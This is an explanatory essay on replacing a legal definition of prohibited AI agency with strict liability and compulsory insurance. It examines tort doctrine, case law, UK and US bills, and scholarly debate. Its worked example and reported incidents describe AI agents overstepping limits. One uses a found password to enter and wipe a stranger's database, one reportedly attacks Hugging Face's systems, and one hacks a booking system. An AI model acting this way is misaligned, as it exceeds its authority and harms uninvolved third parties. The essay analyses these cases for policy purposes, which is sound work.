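# Strict liability and mandatory insurance instead of a legal definition of prohibited AI agency

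## The proposal and the tort law it relies on

Strict liability is a rule of civil law that makes someone who causes a certain kind of harm pay for it, however careful they were. Mandatory insurance is a legal duty to hold cover against such claims before starting a risky activity, as drivers must in most countries. Some lawyers, including law professor Gabriel Weil, would apply strict liability to advanced AI, and some proposals add compulsory insurance. Supporters hope that firms which expect to pay for harm will think harder about which systems they leave running on their own. Legislators would then not need to define which kind of AI agency they prohibit.

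A legal definition of prohibited AI agency is difficult to write. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, with little supervision. A definition-based ban is a statute that forbids AI systems with listed properties, such as long-term planning or unsupervised action. It has to treat those properties as features of the system, but they often come from the way someone uses it. A developer, the firm that trains a model, may sell the same model to thousands of customers. One deployer, the firm or person that puts the model to work, may use it in a chat window, where it answers a question and stops. Another may add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps, and leave it running over a weekend with the company's passwords. The statute must specify in advance which of these products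 is the prohibited agent, even though both use the same model, and who breaks the law when a customer turns one into the other.

Two bills from September 2026 show how drafters handle this. In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a ban drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. The May 2026 text of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its capabilities to neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft also restricts "precursor skills" such as cyberattack, which it defines in terms of agency: a system has the skill only if it can exercise it "independently", with human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" or otherwise falls short of meaningful control. Clause 2 treats as an AI system anything that can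 adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, which leaves it unclear whether the "system" is the bare model or the model with its scaffolding. The maximum sentence for developing a forbidden system is life imprisonment. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November 2026 as the date of the bill's second reading, when the Commons first debates a bill's principle.

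In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within the month. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, first described it as AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". By 23 September, when they unveiled the legislation, the wording in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* was "exceeds" and "across most domains". A prosecutor could at least argue that the earlier wording covers models already on sale, which would be much harder under the later wording. The sponsors kept an alternative test, the capability to destroy or disempower humanity, and added a ban on systems with "precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include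 the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. For the temporary pause on advanced development, the sponsors seem to have preferred a numerical threshold, which Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts at 10^25 computing operations in training. The bill remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

### Negligence and strict liability

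The alternative to such a statute is tort law, under which a person who has suffered harm (the plaintiff) sues whoever they blame for it (the defendant) for money. There is no prosecutor or prison sentence, and the plaintiff only has to show that their account is more likely true than not. In the US, most tort law is state law, which state judges developed case by case. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises it in the *Restatement of Torts*, which courts often follow but don't have to.

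Suppose a freight broker deploys an AI agent, built on a developer's model, and tells it to fill in missing delivery records. The agent finds an old password in an email attachment and uses it to log in to the server of a warehouse company that has no contract with the broker or the developer. While trying to tidy the company's stock database, the agent overwrites it. The company spends $100,000 on recovery and loses $300,000 in profit during the week it is shut.

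Its ordinary claim would be negligence, which is liability only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Nobody can sue the agent, since it is not a legal person, so the court looks at what people chose to do: whether the developer tested the model for this sort of intrusion, and whether the broker restricted the servers the agent could reach. Judge Learned Hand put the standard of care into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a dispute over a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is negligent if

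B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution left undone, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Economists read P as the drop in probability that the precaution would bring about, which makes the comparison one of cost against the expected harm it removes.

In an example with invented figures, if the broker takes no precautions, an accident of this kind has a 5% chance of happening in a year and would cause a $400,000 loss. A list of permitted servers costs $5,000 a year and lowers the chance to 3%, which saves 2% of $400,000, or $8,000 a year, so a broker without the list is negligent. A night clerk who approves every login would remove the remaining 3%, worth $12,000 a year, but would cost $60,000 a year. A broker with the list but no clerk has therefore taken reasonable care, and if the accident happens anyway, the warehouse company bears the whole $400,000.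 Under strict liability, the broker would owe the $400,000 with or without the list. The only change is that the broker, rather than the warehouse company, would bear the $12,000 a year of expected loss that no sensible precaution removes.

Courts seldom have figures like these, least of all for AI agents, whose accident rates nobody has measured for long. Judges tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and jurors look to common practice for help, but common practice does not settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radio receivers that could have picked up storm warnings, even though the industry had not generally adopted them. The standard is not fixed in English law either. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a note from the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes the view of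 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which studied private-law liability for AI harms in England and Wales. The Taskforce expects that what counts as reasonable skill and care in professional work with AI will change over time. A firm deploying an agent today therefore cannot be sure what standard a court will apply to it in three years.

Strict liability is the older idea in some respects, and courts already impose it in scattered places. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords held a mill owner liable when water from his new reservoir burst through old shafts into a neighbour's mine, though he had not himself been careless. American courts hold the keeper of a tiger strictly liable for the injuries it inflicts. They do the same for an abnormally dangerous activity, one such as blasting whose serious risk care cannot remove. Employers answer for wrongs that employees commit in the course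 of their work, and sellers answer for defective products, a route that the taskforce also mentions for AI under English law. (American courts usually judge a product's *design* by weighing its risks against the alternatives, so a good deal of negligence creeps back in there.)

Each of these rules has a trigger, the legal condition that brings a case under strict liability, such as the animal being wild or the product being defective. Once the trigger is met, it no longer matters how careful the defendant was. The warehouse company must still prove that the broker caused its loss and that the loss is of a kind the law compensates. In many states, a court would also reduce the company's award if the company had carelessly left an ex-employee's password valid for three years.

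### Causation and scope of liability

Factual causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. If the logs show that a ransomware gang had wiped the database beyond repair an hour before the agent reached it, the warehouse company's claim fails under either rule.

The conduct that must have caused the harm, however, differs between negligence and strict liability. In negligence it is the careless act or omission. Suppose the broker never set up its list of permitted servers, but the warehouse company's server would have been on the list anyway, because the agent had a legitimate reason to read public shipping notices there. The broker was careless, but its carelessness did not cause the damage, so the broker wins. Under strict liability for running the agent, the relevant conduct is running the agent, which did cause the damage. The plaintiff also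 does not have to find a single cause. The developer's training and the broker's passwords were both necessary for this accident. Some states let the plaintiff collect the full sum from either of two liable defendants, while others divide it by share of responsibility.

If factual causation were the only test, people would be liable for far too much. Suppose the closed warehouse delays a shipment of medicine, which spoils, and a technician driving in at night to restore the server hits a cyclist. Neither would have happened without the agent. Courts therefore also consider the scope of liability, which limits the harms a person must pay for to some of those they caused. Older cases and many lawyers call it proximate cause. The third *Restatement* confines liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. A careful broker restricts its agent in order to protect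 other people's data, so the harm to the database is within the scope of liability and the cyclist's injury is almost certainly outside it. A court could decide either way on the spoiled medicine.

Under strict liability, the court has no careless act to start from, so it must identify the danger that justified the rule. *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954) is a well-known example. Vibrations from blasting frightened mother mink on a ranch in Washington state, and they killed their young. The blasting undoubtedly caused the loss, and blasting is a standard example of an activity subject to strict liability. But the state's supreme court refused to apply strict liability, because blasting is so dangerous due to the risk of flying debris and shattered buildings, not the risk of frightening mink.

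### Damages and insurance

Compensatory damages make good the plaintiff's actual loss, which for the warehouse company appears to be $400,000. But American courts often refuse negligence claims by strangers for purely financial loss, without bodily injury or damage to property. In insurance disputes, courts have disagreed about whether data count as property. A federal court in Arizona treated the loss of programming and data as physical damage in *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), while a federal appeals court held that data are not tangible property in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003). Both courts were interpreting policy wording rather than tort law, so neither ruling settles what the broker owes. If data do not count, the warehouse company may recover little or nothing in negligence, however careless the broker was.

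Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish or deter. Most US states require more than ordinary carelessness, something like malice or conscious disregard of a known risk. Managers who left the agent on after engineers twice warned them that it was logging in to strangers' servers might meet this standard. The US Supreme Court has held that the Constitution limits the size of punitive awards, and English courts make them only in narrow categories of cases. One part of the liability proposals would extend punitive damages to near misses, which are small accidents that could have become catastrophes from the same cause.

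Few firms would pay a large award from their own funds. Under a liability insurance contract, the insurer charges a premium and pays what the policyholder owes to others, usually including legal costs, up to a stated limit. The underwriter, who decides whether to offer cover and at what price, may require the list of permitted servers, raise the premium for an agent that works at night, or exclude AI losses altogether. Cover also gives the broker less reason to take care, because the insurer will pay, though deductibles and higher premiums after a claim restore part of that incentive. Insurers do not normally cover harm that the policyholder intended, and several states forbid them to cover punitive damages. The warehouse company may also have a policy, in which case its insurer can pay first and then sue the broker in the company's place. Ordinary liability cover is often voluntary, but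 the proposals for compulsory cover would require it for AI so that there is money to pay claims.

### Who decides

In an American trial, the judge decides questions of law and the jury decides questions of fact, though the line between them is not always clear. The judge decides whether the broker owed the warehouse company a duty of care. The jury decides whether the broker was careless, whether that caused the loss, usually whether the loss falls within the scope of liability, and how much money is due. A judge can take a claim away from the jury if no reasonable jury could accept it, and can reduce an excessive award. In England, a judge sitting alone decides nearly every negligence claim.

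A judge decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. A jury gives no reasons, so its verdict that a broker was careless on a particular night binds the parties but gives other firms little guidance. If a judge rules that leaving an AI agent unattended is abnormally dangerous, and the state's highest court endorses that ruling, it governs every later case in the state. The ruling would work much like a clause in a statute, except that it would make those who engage in the activity liable for the harm it causes without forbidding it.

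### Two claims about the definition

Supporters of the liability approach can claim that it makes a legal definition of an autonomous agent unnecessary. The broker knows things about its own agent that no legislator could know, such as which passwords it holds, how often it has strayed from its instructions, and how much a night of unattended work is worth. If the broker must pay for whatever harm follows, it will compare the expected bill with the profit, and switch the agent off or have a person supervise it wherever the bill is larger. A firm also gains nothing by redesigning its product to fall outside a statutory definition.

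The opposing claim is that courts and insurers must still decide what counts as the dangerous activity, but later and case by case. A court that holds the broker strictly liable has to specify whether the liability comes from using AI at all, leaving it unattended or giving it passwords. An ordinary script with a bug can also overwrite a stranger's database, and the court must explain why the same rule does or does not cover that accident. An insurer that excludes "autonomous AI" from a policy has to defend that wording when a claim arrives. On this view, judges and insurers settle through judgments and policy exclusions what Parliament or Congress would have debated in public, and firms learn what the limit is only after someone has exceeded it.

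## Why strict liability could deter autonomous deployment without defining it

A firm that uses an AI agent decides how carefully to run it, for instance whether to list the servers it may reach. It also decides whether to run it at all, for how many hours and on which tasks, which economists call the activity level. The economic case for strict liability is that it affects both the care firms take and their activity level, whereas a negligence rule mostly affects care.

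In the freight broker's case, an expected loss of $12,000 a year remained even with the list of permitted servers. Suppose the agent is worth $8,000 a year to the broker after the cost of the list. Under negligence, the broker keeps it running because the warehouse companies bear the $12,000. Together, the broker and the warehouse companies are $4,000 a year worse off than without the agent. Under strict liability, the broker would pay $12,000 a year for a benefit of $8,000, so it would go back to having clerks chase the missing records.

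The economist Steven Shavell set out the argument formally in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), and in 2018 he used it to argue that courts are wrong to reserve strict liability for uncommon activities. The usual example is driving. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines running someone over in his SUV. The court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other road users. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way and not examine the decision to train and deploy a poorly understood system.

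### A price for leaving the agent alone

The same reasoning applies to autonomy, as an example with invented figures shows. An agent that works unattended earns a firm 10 and causes expected harm of 5 to third parties. If a person approves each step, the agent is slower, earns 7 and causes expected harm of 1. If courts regard unattended use as reasonable care, the firm owes nothing under negligence either way, so it compares 10 with 7 and runs the agent unattended. Under strict liability it compares 10 − 5 = 5 with 7 − 1 = 6 and has a person approve each step. The legislature doesn't need to define autonomy, because the firm responds to the difference in the claims it expects.

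Strict liability makes the firm pay for damage but does not forbid it from leaving the agent unattended. If the unattended agent earned 12, the firm would keep 7 after paying for the damage, compared with 6 if it supervised the agent, so it would leave the agent unattended. That result would satisfy an economist but not a legislator who wants no such agents to exist.

The example also favors strict liability by assuming that courts applying negligence would not examine the decision to leave the agent unattended, or would examine it badly. Approval costs the firm 3 in lost earnings and removes 4 of expected harm, so a court that applied the Hand formula to that decision would find it negligent. The firm would then compare 5 with 7 and choose approval under negligence too, so strict liability would not change the outcome.

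Legal scholars disagree about whether courts would treat releasing a risky AI model as negligent. In a July 2026 manuscript, Weil argued that some AI failures come from emergent behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, so a court could not identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that a jury can find it careless to release a model despite such a risk. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where they cannot do so without substantial risk. Ramakrishnan also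 found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers he found all said that they had taken reasonable precautions.

These authorities probably fit a developer that releases a model with a known and serious danger better than the broker. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts leave most driving decisions alone because social norms permit them. If it becomes normal for brokers to run agents overnight, a judge may see a night of unattended work much as judges now see a car trip, and Shavell's argument would then apply fully.

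### Five premises

Strict liability works as it does in the example only if five conditions hold. The firm must know the risk better than the legislature does. Victims must be able to trace the harm to the firm. The firm must be able to pay, and its managers must respond to the liability they expect. Finally, autonomy must increase the harm that the firm pays for.

Firms surely know more than legislators about their own agents. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, give this as a main reason to prefer liability under uncertainty, since companies choose the safety measures and courts decide only after the facts are in. But a firm can still know too little about its agents. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that attackers had broken into its systems earlier that month. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its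 own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

Firms' estimates of their own risk may also err in a predictable direction. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. If liability's deterrent effect depends on each company's own view of its risk, the companies that release the most will be those that judge their models safest, even if that judgment is irrational.

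Liability can give a firm reasons to know less. A developer that serves its model through its own computers can log what customers do with it. If it instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can run a copy without the developer logging it, and the victim of a cyberattack may never prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that the developer benefits from this loss of evidence under both negligence and strict liability, but under negligence a court might hold the riskier form of release against it, a deterrent that strict liability removes. In 2024 he and his co-authors suggested that strict liability might overcome firms' reluctance to investigate risks, because a record of known dangers would no longer help to prove carelessness. By 2026 he thought it would do so only partially at best, in part because such a record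 can still help a plaintiff win punitive damages.

Harm that nobody traces to the firm, and awards that it cannot pay, both weaken the incentive, and the example shows by how much. Let s be the share of the harm that the firm expects to pay for. It chooses human approval only if

7 − s > 10 − 5s,

which means that s must exceed three quarters. A firm that expected to pay for half the damage would clear 7.5 from the unattended agent and 6.5 from the supervised one. The threshold depends on the invented figures, but some such threshold exists whenever supervision costs the firm money.

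Strict liability deters only if managers respond to it. Ramakrishnan thinks the assumption of rational self-interest is most plausible for sophisticated companies, and frontier developers fit that description better than a small freight broker does. Delay may matter more. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort claim can take years or even decades to reach final judgment, by which time the manager who left the agent running may have moved on. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that the expectation of liability shapes decisions, so legislatures should announce the rule in advance. He would also require insurance, so that a firm pays for its risk in premiums from the day it deploys.

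The claim that strict liability can replace a definition depends on the premise about autonomy. Suppose the human approver clicks "yes" to everything, so harm under approval is also 5. The firm then compares 5 with 2, dismisses the approver and lets the agent act without approval. That may be the right decision, since the approver was useless, but strict liability has not discouraged autonomous use in particular, only whatever produces claims that the firm has to pay.

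Many of those claims currently come from conversations with chatbots. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to wrongful death, mental distress and a "dangerous public nuisance". Ramakrishnan thinks consumer chatbots plausibly bring significantly more liability exposure than equally profitable business services, because some consumers have mental-health problems. A developer facing strict liability for all harm might therefore cut back its chatbot and sell more unattended agents to companies, the opposite of what the proposal's supporters want.

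Autonomous agents also do harm that no one will pay for. Axios described an Australian user who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Few people would sue over a fitness class, though the same behaviour could do great damage elsewhere. At the other extreme, the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) attributes most of the expected harm from AI to catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. If Weil is right, s falls well below three quarters for the systems that worry him most, and operators would keep running them under ordinary strict liability. He proposes adding punitive damages for near misses.

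### Centrepiece or gap-filler

In 2024, Weil debated van der Merwe and colleagues in the online journal *Lawfare* over how much of AI governance could be left to tort law. Van der Merwe and colleagues give it a subsidiary role. They like that courts can judge each accident on its merits without a regulator having to keep its rules up to date, and that a company would have to lobby many courts in many states to capture the system. But if they had to choose between the two, they would choose regulation. Some of their reasons are practical, such as the difficulty of proving how a model caused a loss and the slow pace at which judges develop doctrine. They also argue that damages cannot deter harm beyond what a company is worth, and that some harms, such as election interference, seldom give any one person a claim.

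Weil starts from the idea of a negative externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. The textbook remedy is to make the responsible party pay. Governments can do this for climate change with a tax on carbon dioxide, because they can measure emissions but can hardly trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil thinks the reverse is true of AI. Nobody can measure the risk that a developer adds by training a model, so nobody can tax it, but victims will often be able to trace an injury to a particular system. He adds that regulators would have to estimate the risk before an accident, when they know less than a jury will know afterwards.

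He also argues that rules cannot make companies look for safety measures that nobody has invented yet, whereas a firm that pays for every accident profits from finding them. He says that van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that only strict liability has this effect. Their article makes a weaker claim, that strict liability gives especially clear incentives to go beyond regulation but negligence liability can too, for instance when a company falls short of safety standards that the rest of the industry follows.

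Shavell had analysed the general choice in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). In his account, liability works better where firms understand their risks better than a regulator would, and it is cheap to administer because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better where firms could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. These considerations favour liability for the broker's overwritten database, because the broker knows its agent and can be identified from the logs, and an ordinary insurance policy might cover $400,000. The developer of an agent used to engineer a pandemic may still know more than a regulator, but could never pay for the harm.

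Much of the disagreement, but not all, therefore comes from the size of the accident each side has in mind. Weil and Arnold consider the case for liability particularly strong for extreme risks because regulators do not yet know which precautions to prescribe. That argument addresses Shavell's point about knowledge but not his point about ability to pay, which is left to the additional measures of punitive damages and compulsory insurance. Without those measures, van der Merwe and colleagues have the stronger argument about catastrophes.

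The two sides differ less in practice than Weil's title suggests. Both want legislatures to clarify the liability rules, and both see a possible use for compulsory insurance. Weil concedes that liability works poorly if catastrophes arrive without smaller accidents first, or if companies move abroad. He also accepts that if a model published by Meta helped Chinese laboratories catch up, and this pushed OpenAI into a careless release, no court would hold Meta liable for the resulting harm. He thinks some direct regulation may be warranted for publicly released models.

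### The reward for care

Under strict liability, the law rewards a firm for taking care only by leaving it with fewer accidents to pay for. That is enough incentive for a solvent firm, because it saves a dollar for every dollar of harm it prevents. The incentive falls short when the harm would exceed the firm's assets.

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk. An advanced regime costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. Since the developer cannot lose more than $5 billion, it multiplies each risk by that sum and not by $200 billion. Adding the result to the cost of each regime gives the developer's total expected cost, in millions of dollars:

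| Safety regime | Strict liability | Negligence, if the advanced regime is reasonable care | Negligence, if only the comprehensive regime is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Under strict liability the developer stops at the basic regime, although the advanced one would prevent another $1 billion of expected harm for $40 million. Under negligence it pays for the advanced regime if that is enough to escape liability. The last column is less favourable to Ramakrishnan. A court that followed the Hand formula would demand the comprehensive regime, which on his figures would cost the developer $190 million more than the basic one and save it at most $50 million in expected payments. A developer that cared only about money would therefore go back to the basic regime, although Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives a significant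 incentive to adopt the comprehensive one as well. Negligence does better than strict liability here only when courts set a standard that the developer finds worth meeting.

He also argues that strict liability would weaken the influence of a company's chief lawyer. Under negligence, the lawyer can tell the board that more testing offers some protection against ruin. Without that argument, more of the decisions pass to businesspeople and programmers. Weil would answer all of this by pointing to the insurer, which has its own reasons to insist on testing if it must pay the claim.

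### Benefits the firm does not capture

Strict liability can deter unattended use even when it would be better overall, because a firm pays for all the harm it causes but isn't paid for all the good it does. Suppose the unattended agent in the earlier example also speeds up deliveries for people who pay nothing for the improvement, which is worth 3 to them. The unattended agent is then worth 10 + 3 − 5 = 8 to everyone together, against 6 for the supervised one. The firm doesn't receive the 3, so it still compares 5 with 6 and chooses supervision. A court applying a negligence rule could count the 3 and find unattended use reasonable.

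Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection for AI systems with many uses. A developer that had to pay whenever someone harmed themselves with information about medicine doses would train its model to refuse far too many questions. He notes that liability has probably already driven socially valuable products such as vaccines off the market or reduced their supply.

Shavell and Weil both answer that governments should subsidize such benefits rather than let firms leave their victims uncompensated. Weil adds that where a developer can cut risk cheaply without losing much of the benefit, liability will mostly push it to do so. In theory a subsidy works, but only if it is paid for unattended use alone. If the government gives the firm 3 whatever it does, the firm compares 8 with 9 and still chooses supervision. The subsidy statute would therefore have to define unattended use, and liability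 was supposed to make that definition unnecessary. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that a developer strictly liable for misuse of its code-writing model has a strong incentive, however large its general subsidy, to make the model refuse to write code that a user might use to harm someone.

How serious this is depends on the product. An agent that fills in delivery records mainly saves money for the broker and its customers, who pay for the service, so the broker captures most of the benefit. The provider of a chatbot that helps people recognise a serious illness probably captures much less of the benefit.

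### Unpredictable courts

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Ball (2025) objects to using tort law to govern the development of frontier models. He points out that the vast majority of tort cases end in dismissal or settlement and set no precedent, and that courts have awarded very different sums for similar harms. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and municipalities struggling to afford or obtain insurance. He fears that jurors with no expertise would write the first real standards for AI, based on the facts of whichever case came before them, and that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months.

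Ball also expects plaintiffs to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from the Chinese company Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If a firm caused harm by deploying Manus, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it had contributed. Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, whose providers American law largely shields from liability for what their customers do. He proposes that government license private bodies to certify developers, and that certified developers be immune from tort claims over misuse by customers.

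Some of this is an argument against negligence. Under strict liability, jurors would not have to decide what a careful AI developer does, which is why Weil considers it the easier rule to apply. The size of awards and the choice of defendant would still be hard to predict. Ball's comparison with the telephone network is about misuse, and he accepts that OpenAI could and probably should face liability if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers. Much autonomous harm falls between these cases. When a user tells an agent to make money and it breaks into bank accounts, a court applying Ball's immunity would have to decide whether the user misused the agent or the agent went wrong by itself.

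The legal scholars who spoke to Axios in August 2026 thought courts could handle such cases, though probably not through strict liability. Anat Lior of Drexel University said a court need not look inside the model to find fault. If a self-driving car runs a red light, the court can infer from that alone that something was wrong. She thought frontier developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy a model should share it when their choices contribute to the harm. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington thought courts were unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. He expects negligence liability to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. But plaintiffs would have to show how a company was careless in its testing, release,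 monitoring or safeguards, while the industry is still working out what reasonable practice is.

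## Which AI activities would be strictly liable

Calo's prediction that courts will not hold AI makers strictly liable under current law depends on what triggers strict liability. American courts already have a general test for abnormally dangerous activities, which they developed mostly in cases about explosives and chemicals. For AI, legislators and campaigners have proposed replacing this test with computing thresholds, casualty counts or an official list.

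### The abnormal-danger test

Section 520 of the second *Restatement of Torts*, which Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability* reprints, gives judges six factors for identifying such activities:

- (a) a high risk of some harm to other people or their property
- (b) the likelihood that any harm will be great
- (c) the inability of reasonable care to eliminate the risk
- (d) how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
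- (e) how inappropriate the activity is to the place
- (f) how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Judges weigh these together, and a plaintiff need not satisfy all six.

Section 20 of the third *Restatement* requires the plaintiff to meet only two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Simmons (2009) counts the removal of factor (f), the activity's value to the community, among the most significant changes from the second *Restatement*. An AI developer in a state that follows the second *Restatement* can argue that negligence should govern its models because they speed up medical research, but a judge in a state that follows the third should ignore that argument.

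The warehouse company whose database the freight broker's agent overwrote could have trouble meeting the shorter test. A court may not regard lost data as physical harm. The danger must also remain when everyone takes care, including the warehouse company, which could have cancelled the old password.

The condition that matters most for AI agents is that an activity can be strictly liable only if it is not in common usage. A court might hold the first few firms that leave agents running strictly liable, then drop the rule once thousands of firms do the same, even though the total harm is then much larger. Shavell would remove this condition and apply strict liability based only on how dangerous the activity is.

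Familiarity helps defendants in other ways too. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), which Open Casebook also reprints, an apparently friendly ram knocked down an 82-year-old farmer in Washington state and broke five of his ribs. He asked the court to make owners strictly liable for all rams, arguing that everyone knows rams are dangerous. The court refused, partly because the temper that makes a ram dangerous also makes it useful for breeding. It added that negligence law already requires more care with a more dangerous animal. A firm that runs AI agents could similarly argue that the autonomy that makes them dangerous also makes them useful, because customers pay for agents that act without asking them.

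### One spill, two descriptions

The best-known modern case on abnormally dangerous activities began in January 1979, when a railway tank car carrying 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic chemical, leaked in a yard in the Chicago suburbs. About 3,000 people had to leave their homes. The yard belonged to the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, which spent $981,022.75 on the clean-up and sued American Cyanamid, the company that had made the chemical and loaded the car.

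In *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled for the railroad. Judge Moran described the activity as transporting acrylonitrile in bulk through a Chicago residential area. Care made a spill unlikely but could not rule one out. He gave most weight to the location, because a spill there would do much more harm than one in open country.

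Cyanamid argued that such shipments were common because they took place almost daily. Moran answered that common usage depends on how many people do something, not how often they do it, and very few people ship 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile. The *Restatement* similarly treats household wiring as common usage, but not the transmission of electricity through high-tension lines.

The railroad had wanted a narrower description, "transporting acrylonitrile in a defective tank car". Moran rejected it, because Illinois courts ask whether an activity is dangerous even when nothing is wrong with the equipment. Otherwise a plaintiff could turn any careless act into an abnormally dangerous activity by writing the carelessness into the description.

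The Seventh Circuit reversed the ruling on appeal in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1990). Judge Richard Posner reasoned that negligence law could deal with the leak, because a well-maintained tank car hardly ever leaks and somebody's carelessness had caused this one. Acrylonitrile was only the fifty-third most hazardous of the 125 hazardous materials American railways carried in the greatest volume, and Moran's reasoning would have made shippers strictly liable for at least the 52 worse ones. Shippers also could not easily send these materials around Chicago, because railway lines meet in big cities.

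Posner also thought that the railroad had based its claim on the wrong activity. Abnormal danger, he wrote, is a property "not of substances, but of activities". The dangerous activity, if there was one, was transporting the chemical. A manufacturer does not carry on an abnormally dangerous activity merely because its product becomes dangerous after it leaves the premises, even if the manufacturer could foresee the danger. According to notes to the Illinois Courts' jury instructions, a federal court also held that manufacturing PCBs, which are toxic industrial chemicals, was not abnormally dangerous.

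Posner's ruling did not depend entirely on how he described the activity. He said he would have ruled the same way if Cyanamid had carried the chemical itself, because the railroad had not shown that careful transport was dangerous enough for strict liability. Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, considers the outcome sensible but doubts that the *Restatement*'s criteria help much in choosing between strict liability and negligence. Two able judges applied the same six factors to the same spill and reached opposite results, so a firm deploying AI can hardly be confident about how a court would apply them to a new technology.

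### Training, deploying and leaving an agent alone

"Deploying an AI system" would almost certainly fail the test. It covers spam filters and spell checkers as well as agents, so it is common and mostly harmless.

"Training a frontier model", meaning one of the most capable models of its time, is uncommon because few companies can afford it. Its danger is harder to establish, because most of the feared physical harm would come later, when somebody uses the model. That puts the developer in Cyanamid's position. Posner's rule about manufacturers fits developers who publish their model's weights well, because the product leaves their premises. Many others run the model on their own computers and let customers send it requests. A plaintiff could argue that such a developer is still carrying on the activity when the harm happens, as a railway is when its train leaks. If courts accepted that distinction,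 they would treat developers who give up control of their models more leniently than those who keep it.

Posner also wrote that there would be an argument for making manufacturers strictly liable if Cyanamid could have made a less hazardous chemical that served the same purpose. A plaintiff might similarly argue that a developer could have trained a less autonomous model that did the same work. The court would then have to decide what makes one model less autonomous than another, which is the question that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

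The case for strict liability also depends on whether care can prevent the harm. Posner's example of a good case for it was *Guille v. Swan* (1822), in which a balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden and the crowd that ran to help him trampled the vegetables. He had not been careless, since nobody at the time could land a balloon at a chosen spot, but he still had to pay. An AI developer resembles the balloonist if Weil is right that nobody can predict or prevent some AI failures, but resembles the shipper of acrylonitrile if ordinary precautions, such as a list of permitted servers, would prevent nearly all of them.

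"Running an unattended agent" describes the broker's conduct better than either of the other phrases. Whether the activity is in common usage depends on how many firms and people do it, which changes from year to year. A plaintiff could narrow the description to "running an unattended agent with control of industrial equipment", as Moran separated high-tension lines from household wiring, but not to "running an agent without a list of permitted servers", because the missing list, like the defective tank car, is a fault in how the activity was carried out. It is less clear whether a court would accept "running an agent that holds other people's passwords", because holding the passwords might be part of the activity or might be the broker's carelessness.

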